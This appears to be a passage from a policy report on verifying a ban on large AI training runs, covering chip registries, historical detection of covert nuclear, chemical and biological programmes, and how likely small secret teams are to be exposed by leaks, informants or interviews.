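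Under a permanent ban, lawful developers would not be racing ahead, so it would no longer help that the hidden share was small. Running at half speed, with the work perfectly divided, unmonitored chips would reach the treaty's upper limit in these times:

| H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Most that the treaty allows together outside a monitored facility | 4 years |
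| 1,000 | A one-megawatt data centre | 23 days |
| 200,000 | Low end of the diversion estimate | Under 3 hours |
| 660,000 | Median estimate of smuggling to China | 50 minutes |
| 1.5 million | Median diversion estimate | 22 minutes |

No real training run divides that neatly, so the shortest times only indicate scale. Even a registry that traced 99% of the world's chips would leave far too many untraced to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by counting alone. Inspectors would have to rely on other evidence to find the last 1%, or at least to keep them from being used together.

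A registry also has to run without a break. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises the planners for assuming the political transformation their plan requires. He cites their own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If it collapsed and governments revived it five years later, they would have to search for every chip made during those five years.

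### Chips made before the count began

If a chip registry opened tomorrow, an unknown number of chips would already be in use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its title question unanswered. It tries to count every chip China has obtained, and a companion article works backwards from the computing that Chinese AI models need.

Old chips wear out, but perhaps not very quickly. The Llama 3 training run used 16,384 H100s and was interrupted once every three hours, which gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. If each interruption had destroyed a chip, about 18% would have failed in a year, but many interruptions had other causes, and operators could repair some of the faults. At 18% a year, 660,000 chips would shrink to about 93,000 after a decade, while at 5% nearly 400,000 would remain. Chips in storage should last longer than chips in constant use.

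Better algorithms could also offset the loss of chips to wear. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of the operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falling threefold each year. If that continued, a stock that lost 18% of its chips annually would still become about two and a half times as useful every year. Their treaty therefore restricts research as well as hardware.

Governments could instead destroy the existing chips and dismantle the supply chain. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, which would give others much longer to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so people could continue using today's AI, even though this would mean less warning if a country openly broke the treaty.

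### Gaming computers

Consumer hardware is a harder problem because so many people own it. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025 performs about a fifth as many operations a second as an H100, so 80 of them have roughly the computing power of the treaty's 16-chip limit. If the limit had to fall by two-thirds each year to keep up with improvements in algorithms, it would fall to the power of a single gaming card in about four years.

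That card would still be a poor substitute for a data-centre chip such as the H100. It has less memory and much slower connections to other cards, and both matter when many processors train one large model. A registry covering gaming cards would include millions of homes, and officials would have to investigate every card that someone sold for cash or threw away. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers at all, and they consider it morally undesirable to try.

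### Could someone build a small chip factory?

If governments controlled every existing AI chip, a covert project could still try to make its own, but amateur chipmaking is far too primitive. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, while an H100 AI chip has 80 billion.

Older commercial factories are a more realistic concern. Google's first AI chip, which it began using in 2015, was made with much less advanced manufacturing technology than the H100. It could perform 92 trillion eight-bit operations a second on about 75 watts. On paper, 22 of them would match an H100 while using a little over twice the power. Google designed the chip only to run trained models, and its memory was too slow for training large ones. Even so, a ban that covered only the most advanced factories would leave others able to make useful AI chips. Auditors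 would have to check what those factories were making, including the ones that mostly make parts for cars and appliances.

Today's chip factories are large partly because they have to make millions of chips cheaply. A covert project might need only a few dozen and be willing to pay almost any price for them. Laboratories can already draw very fine patterns with an electron beam, but the beam traces each pattern bit by bit, which is far too slow for mass production. If a small workshop took a month to make one chip comparable to an H100, it would need more than five years to make 64. A monitor would have many chances to notice the work in that time, but a tenfold speedup would cut the production time to about six months.

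No physical law requires a chip factory to be large, but making advanced chips currently takes very pure materials, dozens of precisely aligned layers and specialists in several fields. A registry could cover lithography machines and their spare parts as well as chips. There are far fewer of these machines than chips, and the most advanced ones are hard to keep running without their manufacturer's help. If a simpler process ever produced adequate chips, the monitor would have to look for its materials and the people who knew how to use it.

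## How often have secret nuclear, chemical and biological projects been caught?

A worldwide chip registry would be new, but governments have hunted for one another's secret weapons projects for about eighty years. Towards the end of the Second World War, American planes collected air over Germany so that analysts could test it for radioactive xenon, a gas produced by splitting uranium (Schoeppner, 2018, *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*). The analysts found none, and Germany turned out not to have a working reactor.

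Nuclear weapons projects should be the easiest to detect. A first bomb takes roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and making either requires industrial plants that handle radioactive material.

### Reactors, reprocessing and centrifuges

To make plutonium, a state irradiates uranium in a reactor and then separates the plutonium from the used fuel, a chemical step called reprocessing. To make highly enriched uranium, it raises the share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7%, typically to 90%. Most new enrichment plants do this with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall.

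A running reactor gives off a lot of heat, which satellites can detect when it reaches a river or a cooling tower. A finished reprocessing plant looks much like other industrial buildings, but it releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas. Centrifuges are compact and need only about a fiftieth of the electricity of gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method. They also leak very little. The commercial plant at Gronau in Germany releases the equivalent of two grams of natural uranium a year, and most of that is dust drawn in from the surrounding air.

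That figure comes from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2007*, which rated how well outsiders could detect each step:

| Step | Satellite images | Air sampling near a known site | Air sampling across a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reprocessing | No | Yes | Large plants only |
| Gaseous diffusion | Yes | Likely | No |
| Centrifuge enrichment | No | Unlikely | No |

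Satellites have improved since 2007, but sharper pictures of a roof don't help much when the building underneath could be any workshop.

### Four secret programmes

After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, mainly with large electromagnets that most experts thought obsolete. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre about twice a year. They checked Iraq's declared fuel while Iraqi scientists did undeclared work elsewhere on the same site. OTA, the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, wrote in 1995 that the agency had lacked the political backing and resources to look for covert facilities.

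The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. A defector described the magnets, and that June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Inspectors also wiped equipment at one wrecked facility with cotton cloths, which according to the IAEA picked up uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched. Later samples showed that Iraq's uranium had come from three ore bodies. According to the IAEA, one was a domestic source that Iraq tapped through a phosphate plant.

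Iran's centrifuge programme began in 1985 and stayed out of public view for about 17 years. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Western intelligence agencies may have already known about Natanz, but the IAEA did not get inside until February 2003. Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a workshop in Tehran until it had renovated the workshop, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium.

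Syria started building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001. Satellites photographed the building, but nothing on the outside identified it as a reactor. Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside the building in early 2007, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it that September. The reactor had never run, so it had produced no heat or radioactive gas, and the "yes" in the table's first row would not have applied to it. Schoeppner notes that nobody has publicly identified the plant where Syria would have separated the plutonium.

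North Korea obtained centrifuge technology from Pakistan in the late 1990s. In October 2002 American officials accused it of running a secret enrichment programme, largely because of its purchases. In 2007 American laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on aluminium that North Korea had handed over to prove its innocence, but outsiders still had no confirmed enrichment site. In November 2010 the North Koreans showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was at Yongbyon, the country's best-known and most photographed nuclear complex, and the North Koreans had apparently installed the machines in the year and a half since expelling the inspectors.

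| Programme | Began about | Exposed | Years hidden | What first exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Defeat in war, a defector and inspections |
| Iran, enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | Announcement by exiles |
| Syria, reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs from inside |
| North Korea, enrichment | 1997 | 2002 (site in 2010) | 5 | Purchases |

People and purchases exposed these programmes, and instruments mostly confirmed what somebody had already reported. Four exposures in 37 years of concealment give a discovery rate of about 0.11 a year. At that rate, a monitor would catch about two-thirds of projects that last ten years and a tenth of those that last one. Malaysia's electricity company finds illegal Bitcoin mines at a considerably higher rate, 0.3 to 1 per mine per year, although the mines are much smaller targets. However, it doesn't have to search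 a hostile state.

The 0.11 is only a rough guide because it leaves out programmes that nobody ever found, which would lower it, and attempts that foreign governments noticed early and stopped, which would raise it. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before its president announced this in 1993. Other governments had long suspected the project but had no confirmation until then. The three enrichment programmes and the reactor also belonged to governments, which could keep visitors out. None of these countries was monitored nearly as densely as countries might be under a permanent ban.

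### Sampling the air for krypton-85

Krypton-85 forms in reactor fuel along with plutonium and stays sealed in the fuel rods until somebody cuts them open. It hardly reacts with anything and rain doesn't wash it out of the air, so it can drift a long way. Half of it decays every 10.8 years, and almost none occurs naturally.

In the 1950s British and American aircraft collected air over the Soviet Union, and analysts measured its krypton. In the 1980s independent American scientists used only published measurements to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made. They took the total krypton-85 in the Northern Hemisphere, corrected it for decay and subtracted what American plants must have released. They based their estimate on the remainder, which was mostly Soviet. Bitcoin's total computing power, also a public figure, later exposed the scale of hidden mining in China in a similar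 way.

The method worked because the Soviet Union made plutonium on a huge scale. Monitors today have to distinguish a small plant's krypton-85 from what other plants have released since 1944. *Detecting Clandestine Plutonium Separation Activities with Krypton-85* (Schöppner, Walker and Glaser, 2015) puts that background at 1.3 to 1.5 becquerels per cubic metre of air, where one becquerel is one radioactive decay a second. Plumes from working plants also make the background fluctuate.

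Measurements are available from two small plants. Scientists took weekly air samples around one at Karlsruhe in Germany between 1985 and 1988. When the plant was separating about 4 kilograms of plutonium a week, this was detectable in 70% of the samples from 5 kilometres away, 40% of those from 39 kilometres and 15% of those from 130 kilometres. Up to one detection in twenty came when the plant had released nothing, probably because of krypton from France or Britain. Conditions were better at Tokai in Japan, which had no other plant in the region at the time. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that a single station 60 kilometres away would very probably have detected the separation of 8 kilograms if the work took no longer than 190 days. Over a longer period, the gas would have been too thin to detect.

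A fixed network would therefore need its stations close together. One proposal for Europe spaces them 300 kilometres apart, which Schoeppner calls prohibitively costly. Monitoring the treaty against nuclear tests requires far fewer stations. About 80 worldwide are enough for a 90% chance of detecting a one-kiloton explosion, because most of the gases they measure decay within days and leave little background.

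The Panel estimated that an automatic station costs about $1 million to set up and $100,000 to $500,000 a year to run. Covering the world's land with one station per 300-kilometre square would take about 1,700 stations, which would cost $1.7 billion to set up and $170 million to $830 million a year to run. Using 100-kilometre squares would cost nine times as much. Even $1.7 billion is far beyond the budget of an agency that spends roughly $200 million a year on all its nuclear inspections. But it is less than the $2.2 billion it would cost to photograph the world's land once with commercial satellites, so governments that feared for their survival could pay it.

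Monitors could instead collect air at random places. If a plant's plume stands out over a share f of the area, then n samples will catch it with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Schöppner and colleagues simulated a plant in South America, where the background is fairly steady. When the plant separated 8 kilograms of plutonium a week, its plume was detectable over about 0.1% of the world's land, and 1,000 random samples would have a 63% chance of finding it. At 8 kilograms a month, the plume was detectable over less than 0.02%, and the chance fell to 15%. By the same formula, a 99.99% chance would take about 9,200 samples at 8 kilograms a week and 55,000 at 8 kilograms a month.

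Monitoring one country is easier than monitoring the whole planet. Schoeppner calculates that about 50 samples a day would give a 90% chance of detecting significant reprocessing somewhere in an area of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of the United States. A plant that makes only one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year would have about an even chance of escaping detection, and a 90% chance of catching it would take about 150 samples a day. Slower plants are harder to detect, even though they run for longer, because their plumes are fainter. A plant that takes a year to produce 8 kilograms of plutonium runs 52 times as long as one that takes a week, but its detectable plume is about 140 times smaller.

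Lawful reprocessing plants cause much of this difficulty. If they all closed, the background would slowly decay, and after thirty years the slow plant's plume would be detectable over 18,000 square kilometres instead of 850. A ban that allows civilian reprocessing is therefore much harder to monitor than one that prohibits it.

### Why there is no krypton network

In the late 1990s the IAEA and six member states spent three years studying whether to sample the environment over whole regions, as Glaser describes in *Detecting clandestine plutonium*. They considered hidden plants making 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. Air sampling gave a better chance of detection per sample than soil, water or vegetation. Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski, who worked for the agency, report in *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards* that the cost could be high even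 under the best conditions. The study also generally assumed that no known nuclear plant was operating nearby, which is optimistic for much of Europe and Asia.

The agency's rules have allowed such sampling since 1997, but only if its Board of Governors, on which member states sit, approves the procedures. By 2007 the agency had never used it. *A Concept for the Affordable and Rapid Deployment of a WAES Capability*, a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, says experts have reassessed the idea many times and mostly found it very costly.

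Money was one weakness. Another was that a krypton network detects only reprocessing, so even an excellent one would probably have missed all four programmes. Iran and North Korea were hiding centrifuges, Israel destroyed Syria's reactor before there was any fuel to reprocess, and Iraq had separated only a few grams of plutonium. The study also looked at enrichment, but it concluded that conventional sampling could not distinguish a small plant's uranium from the natural background. In 2007 nobody had built a detector for the uranium compound that forms when the gas used in enrichment escapes. Such a detector might do better, and the Panel thought it could at least reveal the plants that prepare the gas.

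Inspectors now routinely use cloths like the ones in Iraq instead. By mid-2001, they had collected about 2,000 such samples from more than 100 facilities, according to Kuhn and colleagues. A particle far too small to see can show what a plant has enriched and how far. But this is internal monitoring, so somebody first has to tell the inspectors which facilities to visit.

### What the 90% goal measures

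The IAEA's 90% detection goal comes from its rules for checking material that a state has already declared.

The IAEA's glossary defines detection probability as the chance of identifying an event such as the diversion of one "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Inspectors can't measure every container in a store, so they check a random sample. The detection probability depends on how likely the sample is to include a container somebody has tampered with and how likely the instrument is to detect the tampering. The agency chooses a high, medium or low level of checking, which corresponds to a detection probability of 90%, 50% or 20%.

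Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kilograms has to empty four of them. If the inspectors will accept a chance β of missing all k of the altered containers among N, they need to check about

N(1 − β^(1/k))

of them. With β at 10%, that is 88 containers. If the instrument recognises an emptied container only 80% of the time, the same 88 checks give a detection probability of about 82%. The glossary acknowledges this gap between the chosen level and the achieved one, and *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* describes a simulation that estimates the achieved probability from typical inspection data.

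A secret plant isn't on the list from which inspectors draw their sample, so this calculation gives it no chance of detection. Even at declared plants, a 90% chance can be hard to reach if the plant is large. Schoeppner points out that measurements at a big reprocessing plant are uncertain by about 1%. If 10 tonnes of plutonium pass through in a year, 1% is 100 kilograms, enough for about twelve bombs.

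Checking declared material still makes secret plants less useful. A hidden reprocessing plant needs used fuel, and if inspectors can account for all the fuel from known reactors, the state must also hide a reactor or import fuel in secret. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) defends this older task as the foundation of the whole safeguards system, at a time when the crises over Iraq, Iran and North Korea had drawn attention to undeclared sites. Such checks are less reliable for uranium, since a state with its own mines may have material that inspectors have never counted.

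After Iraq, the agency drafted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit and sample places a state has not declared. When inspectors and the agency's analysts find no sign of undeclared activity in a country, the agency may conclude that all nuclear material there is in peaceful use. In 2024 it reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with such an agreement, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It was still evaluating another 61 for undeclared activity.

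The conclusion is a judgement with no stated probability. How reassuring it is depends on how likely the agency would be to notice a real secret plant. If there is a 5% chance that a state is hiding one, and the agency would notice half of all such plants, then finding nothing lowers the chance to 2.6%. If the agency would notice nine in ten, the chance falls to 0.5%. Nobody has measured the actual detection rate. In 2005 the US National Academies called the potential for secret activity the largest challenge in monitoring nuclear weapons and materials.

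### Project Bacchus

Biological work does not use the rare materials that nuclear inspectors rely on, and laboratories grow dangerous microbes with the same equipment that companies use to make vaccines, enzymes and animal feed. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without any. In another report, OTA judged that it is inherently harder to verify that nobody is producing biological weapons than chemical ones.

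The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency tested how visible a small biological plant would be. *Nevada Test Site*, a reference page by GlobalSecurity, says the project began in 1997, and construction seems to have followed in 1999. A team set up the plant in a small abandoned building on the old nuclear test site in Nevada, at what The Times identifies as Camp 12. The team members, none of them experts in germ warfare, bought ordinary commercial equipment and grew harmless microbes that resemble anthrax. The project was officially called Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures (BACUS), but many writers call it Project Bacchus.

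An army spokeswoman told AlterNet for *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) that the team first wanted to learn how difficult and costly such a plant would be. They then tested whether it gave off anything outsiders could detect. The results are mostly secret. An account quoted in emptywheel's *Project BACUS facility at Dugway has both fermentation and weaponization capabilities* (2011) says detecting such a plant would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", even with the American intelligence services' satellites and other sensors.

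That result is consistent with the physics, since a room-sized plant uses little power, gives off little heat, and its waste air need not contain anything unusual. But the conclusion is second-hand, and one plant can't establish a detection rate, because even a monitor that finds 95% of such plants will miss one in twenty. The test also provides little evidence about internal monitoring, because the staff had government permission, and so no reason to feel uneasy or inform on anyone, and nobody was recording what went on inside every building in Nevada.

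### Biopreparat

Large secret biological programmes can also escape detection. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine company. It grew to dozens of sites and tens of thousands of employees, many of whom worked on weapons.

Western governments had suspicions. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. The Soviet Union blamed tainted meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but the images could not show whether the people inside were making vaccines or weapons.

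Foreign governments learned the scale of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. By then it had run for about 15 years. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991 and left convinced that the programme was real, although their hosts evaded questions and denied it. Russia's president admitted the programme in 1992.

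A nuclear programme of this size would have been very hard to miss. The United States knew that the Soviet Union was making plutonium and could estimate how much. Biopreparat was roughly as large, but the traces it left could also have come from a lawful industry. One of its many workers did eventually defect, but a 15-year delay would be far too long for most bans.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo ran a firm-sized project, with money, scientists and its own buildings. It tried to make biological weapons from about 1990 and failed. In the summer of 1993, people living near its building in Tokyo complained about a foul smell, and local officials collected fluid from the outside of the building. Scientists tested the fluid several years later and found anthrax bacteria of a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

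The sect had more success with the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 it killed seven people in a sarin attack in Matsumoto, and the police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. In July, people near the sect's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of fumes. By November the police had found residue from sarin in the soil there, and a newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. The police planned to raid the compound on 22 March, but on 20 March members of the sect released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

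Nobody caught this project before it succeeded, but that is poor evidence that such projects are undetectable. Neighbours smelled something twice, an official had the anthrax in a bottle, and chemists identified the residue four months before the subway attack. Nobody connected these reports quickly enough, and the police were wary of raiding a religious organisation. A monitor that had the same evidence and could act on it faster would probably have stopped the subway attack. It would have had less chance of preventing the Matsumoto attack, because the clearest evidence came afterwards.

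### Drug laboratories and sewers

Illegal drug laboratories are small, use ordinary chemical equipment and usually operate in ordinary buildings, but their waste sometimes reveals them. Sewers carry waste from a whole city to one place. Suppose a city of 300,000 people produces 60,000 cubic metres of sewage a day, and its residents excrete 30 grams of MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, into it. The sewage contains half a microgram of MDMA per litre. If somebody pours a kilogram of MDMA down a drain, that day's average rises by 17 micrograms per litre, more than thirty times the usual level.

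A high reading could also come from a music festival, but chemists can tell the difference. MDMA molecules come in two mirror-image forms. Illegal laboratories normally make equal amounts of both, but the body breaks one down faster, so urine contains more of the other. In *Enantiomer profiling of high loads of amphetamine and MDMA in communal sewage*, Emke, Evans and colleagues (2014) used this to examine an extremely high reading from Utrecht in 2011. The two forms were present in equal amounts, so the drug had entered the sewer without passing through anyone's body.

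The likely explanation was a police raid on a nearby production site, after which somebody may have dumped the stock. If so, the sewage reading pointed to a laboratory that the police had already found. Emke and colleagues tried the same test on a high amphetamine reading from Eindhoven and could not tell whether people had consumed the drug or dumped it. In another Dutch case, so much waste from amphetamine production entered a small sewage works that it stopped functioning properly, and chemists discovered the dumping when they looked for the cause. An Australian study searched sewage for production chemicals but regularly found only two, both of which have ordinary sources.

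Laboratories work in batches, so occasional sampling can miss their waste. The European Union Drugs Agency's *Wastewater analysis and drugs* describes the agency's regular survey, for which most cities took samples during a single week in spring 2025. A laboratory that dumped its waste on one random day of the year would have about a 2% chance of doing so in that week, and one that dumped it monthly would have a 23% chance. The survey is meant to measure drug consumption. A monitoring program meant to find laboratories would sample every day, and could also put samplers further up the pipes to narrow a reading from a city to a street.

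So small size alone doesn't make a project undetectable. A drug laboratory can be smaller than the Bacchus plant and still produce a strong signal, because it releases a substance that little else in the city produces, and the sewer carries it to the sampler.

### From plutonium to pathogens

Ranked by how distinctive their physical traces are, from most to least, the main fields come out roughly like this:

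| Rank | Field | Most distinctive trace | Where the same trace arises lawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plutonium | Reactor heat and krypton-85 | Power reactors and a few reprocessing plants |
| 2 | Uranium enrichment | Enriched particles, mostly inside the plant | A small number of known plants |
| 3 | Chemical weapons and drugs | Residues and by-products in soil or sewage | Depends on the substance, sometimes nowhere |
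| 4 | AI computing | Large, steady power use and cooling | Other data centres, factories, cold stores |
| 5 | Biological weapons | The organism itself | Hospitals, farms, vaccine makers and nature |

Enrichment and chemistry could reasonably be ranked in the opposite order. Centrifuges are harder to detect from outside than a careless chemical laboratory, but a single swipe sample from inside an enrichment plant can be conclusive, and the material has very few innocent explanations.

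Computing ranks low because heat and electricity use don't reveal what the power was used for. Training an AI model leaves no residue in a room once the machines are gone, whereas a chemist can test a soil sample for sarin years later. Computing would rank higher on purchases, since only a few factories make advanced chips, while thousands of suppliers sell laboratory equipment. If gaming computers became sufficient, purchases would no longer make AI projects easier to detect, and an AI project would be about as hard to distinguish from its surroundings as a biological one.

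## Do small teams still give themselves away?

Even if an AI project looks like an ordinary business, somebody may still talk about it. Defectors, exiles and suspicious purchases exposed most of the secret weapons programmes that governments have uncovered. Those programmes employed large numbers of people, any of whom might defect, boast or confide in a relative. A team of ten has far fewer people who might talk, and AI may soon let an even smaller team do the same work.

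### How fast secrets leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that a hoax as large as a faked moon landing would soon come out, but the model applies equally well to covert projects. Suppose each of N insiders has a chance p of giving the secret away in a given year, deliberately or by accident. One insider stays quiet with probability 1 − p and all of them do with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the yearly chance of exposure is

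1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Grimes treats this as a discovery rate, h. The chance of exposure within D years is then 1 − exp(−hD), the same formula as for repeated inspections.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years, when the agency had about 30,000 staff. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. Grimes allowed for 6,700 insiders in that case. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory, which had about 500 staff, six years after the bureau learned of the problem.

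Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gives a yearly chance of a leak per person, p, of 4.1 in a million for PRISM, 4.2 for Tuskegee and 245 for the FBI laboratory. He used the lowest figure to favour the conspirators. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, gives a similar result. If it had 30,000 employees, one revealing defection in 15 years is about 2.2 per million a year.

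The chance of a leak within ten years depends heavily on the number of insiders:

| Insiders | At 4.1 per million a year | At 245 per million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 2.4% |

If the ten people need only one year, the chance of a leak at the lower rate is about one in 24,000. Grimes thinks that secrets probably last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet.

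### Only the secrets that came out

The model has drawn a good deal of criticism, some of it about the mathematics. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that the curves for groups that shrink over time wrongly showed the total chance of exposure falling, though a secret that has come out can't become secret again. The journal's editor agreed, and Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used a corrected formula with the same p. The error doesn't affect groups of constant size, including those in the table.

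The estimate of p is a bigger problem. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes sampled only exposed secrets, and nobody can count the ones that never came out. The three cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers even published their results in medical journals. And Grimes counted the entire staff of each institution, although only a fraction of them can have known enough to reveal anything.

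The last two errors of method have opposite effects on the estimated rate of exposure. The three cases together represent about 350,000 person-years of secrecy, or 8.6 exposures per million person-years. If nine similar secrets stayed hidden for every one that came out, the true rate would be about 0.9 per million. If only 300 of the National Security Agency's staff knew about PRISM, the rate for that case would be about 400 per million. At those two rates, the chance that a ten-person team leaks within ten years is 0.009% and 4%. The criticisms are serious if the aim is to debunk a conspiracy theory, but they hardly matter here, because even 4% is much too low for a monitor to rely on.

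Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. They worked for or with the institution, found out what was going on and objected. This is more worrying for a monitor, because a ten-person team in a rented building may have no uninvolved colleagues to find out.

Nor does a leak always lead to action. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors over about five years, and they ignored him.

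### What it would take to catch ten people

Grimes's formula never gives a discovery rate above one a year, which is too low for a monitor that needs to be almost certain. It is simpler to ask how likely it is that at least one of ten people talks, if each decides independently. Over D years that probability is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ᴰ, which requires these values of p:

| Chance of catching the team | p needed for a one-year project | p needed for a ten-year project |
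|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% a year | 0.7% a year |
| 90% | 21% | 2.3% |
| 99% | 37% | 4.5% |
| 99.99% | 60% | 8.8% |

Even an even chance of catching a one-year project would require raising Grimes's lowest p about 16,000-fold, or his highest about 270-fold.

Rewards could raise the chance of exposure somewhat. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned AI research, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective against covert projects. His model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Some people clearly do come forward, but the total doesn't show what share of those who knew something did. If rewards raised p a hundredfold, a ten-person team would have a 4% chance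 of exposure over a decade at Grimes's lowest estimate and a 92% chance at his highest. For a one-year project, the figures would be 0.4% and 22%.

People may report a secret AI project for reasons other than money. Scher and colleagues point out that those working on it may fear what they are building. Informants in a state project would also need somewhere safe to go, so Scher and Thiergart propose asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. But a government may see foreign rewards as paying its citizens to defect.

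Rewards also attract false tips. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, former CIA officer Mulligan (2026) warns that AI makes it much easier to fabricate a convincing story for an informant, with documents and photographs to support it. A monitor that paid well for tips would need many people to check them.

### Recruits and interviews

A project may be easiest to betray while its founder is recruiting. If the founder needs nine recruits and one person in three accepts, 27 people will hear the offer. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 24%. At 5% each, it is 75%. Scher suggests sting operations in which officers pose as recruiters for a covert project. Anyone who received a real offer would then have reason to suspect a trap, and reporting it would be the safe response. He also guesses that outlawing the research would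 cut effort on it to 1–10% of its previous level, which should make willing recruits scarcer. None of this would help catch a team that had already formed when the ban began.

Interviews could reach existing teams. According to Baker and colleagues, the advantage of interviews is that employees may reveal a violation unintentionally. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter for frontier AI between thousands and tens of millions, with tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate. If there were 50,000 and each interviewer could see 400 a year, 125 interviewers could talk to all of them annually. At that rate, interviewing 20 million people every year would take 50,000 interviewers.

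If each interview had a 10% chance of exposing a guilty person, interviewing all ten members of a team would have a 65% chance of exposing the team. If only three of them were on the monitor's list, the chance would fall to 27%. Both figures assume that the interviews are independent, which they would not be if the members had agreed on a story.

Experts can also give a project away by falling silent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A ban would make this clue much less useful, because every law-abiding researcher in the field would stop publishing too. Monitors should still read the literature, as nuclear inspectors do. Scher thinks some violators might publish their results openly for ideological reasons.

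### Research in the open

Governments could also require lawful researchers to work in public, so that secrecy would be suspicious. The AI Futures Project recommends this as part of *Plan A*. Its *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes "total research transparency", in which almost all the algorithms, code and experiments of leading AI projects would be visible to everyone at once. American and Chinese auditors would watch the data centres used for research, and anyone could buy computing time there to run experiments. The finished models would stay inside the data centres, protected partly by a limit of about one megabyte a second on all outgoing data.

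An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in the blog Planned Obsolescence that checking compliance would be almost trivial if outsiders could simply look. The writer also calls such openness "a very tall order", because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China.

Openness makes it hard to hide forbidden work inside a lawful laboratory, but it does nothing directly to reveal an undeclared laboratory, which can also use the published research. The planners guess, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, compared with 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed sites. They accept this because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. A permanent ban would change this tradeoff, because there would be little or no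 lawful frontier research to disclose. The planners say that a complete halt to large-scale AI research would make research transparency unnecessary.

### Lie detection

A reliable lie detector would change these numbers more than any reward. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests. But scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, as Scher notes, citing a 2003 review by the US National Research Council. Newer systems use AI to analyse facial movements, gaze and head position. Mulligan cites one that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but expects worse results in the field, where people have more at stake and more time to prepare.

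Suppose the 98% accuracy held for both liars and honest people, and a monitor tested 50,000 researchers, ten of whom belonged to a covert project. The test would flag nearly all ten, along with about 1,000 innocent people. At 80% accuracy, it would flag about eight of the ten and 10,000 innocent people. Repeating the test would help only if its mistakes were random, but someone who looks nervous in one test may well look nervous in the next.

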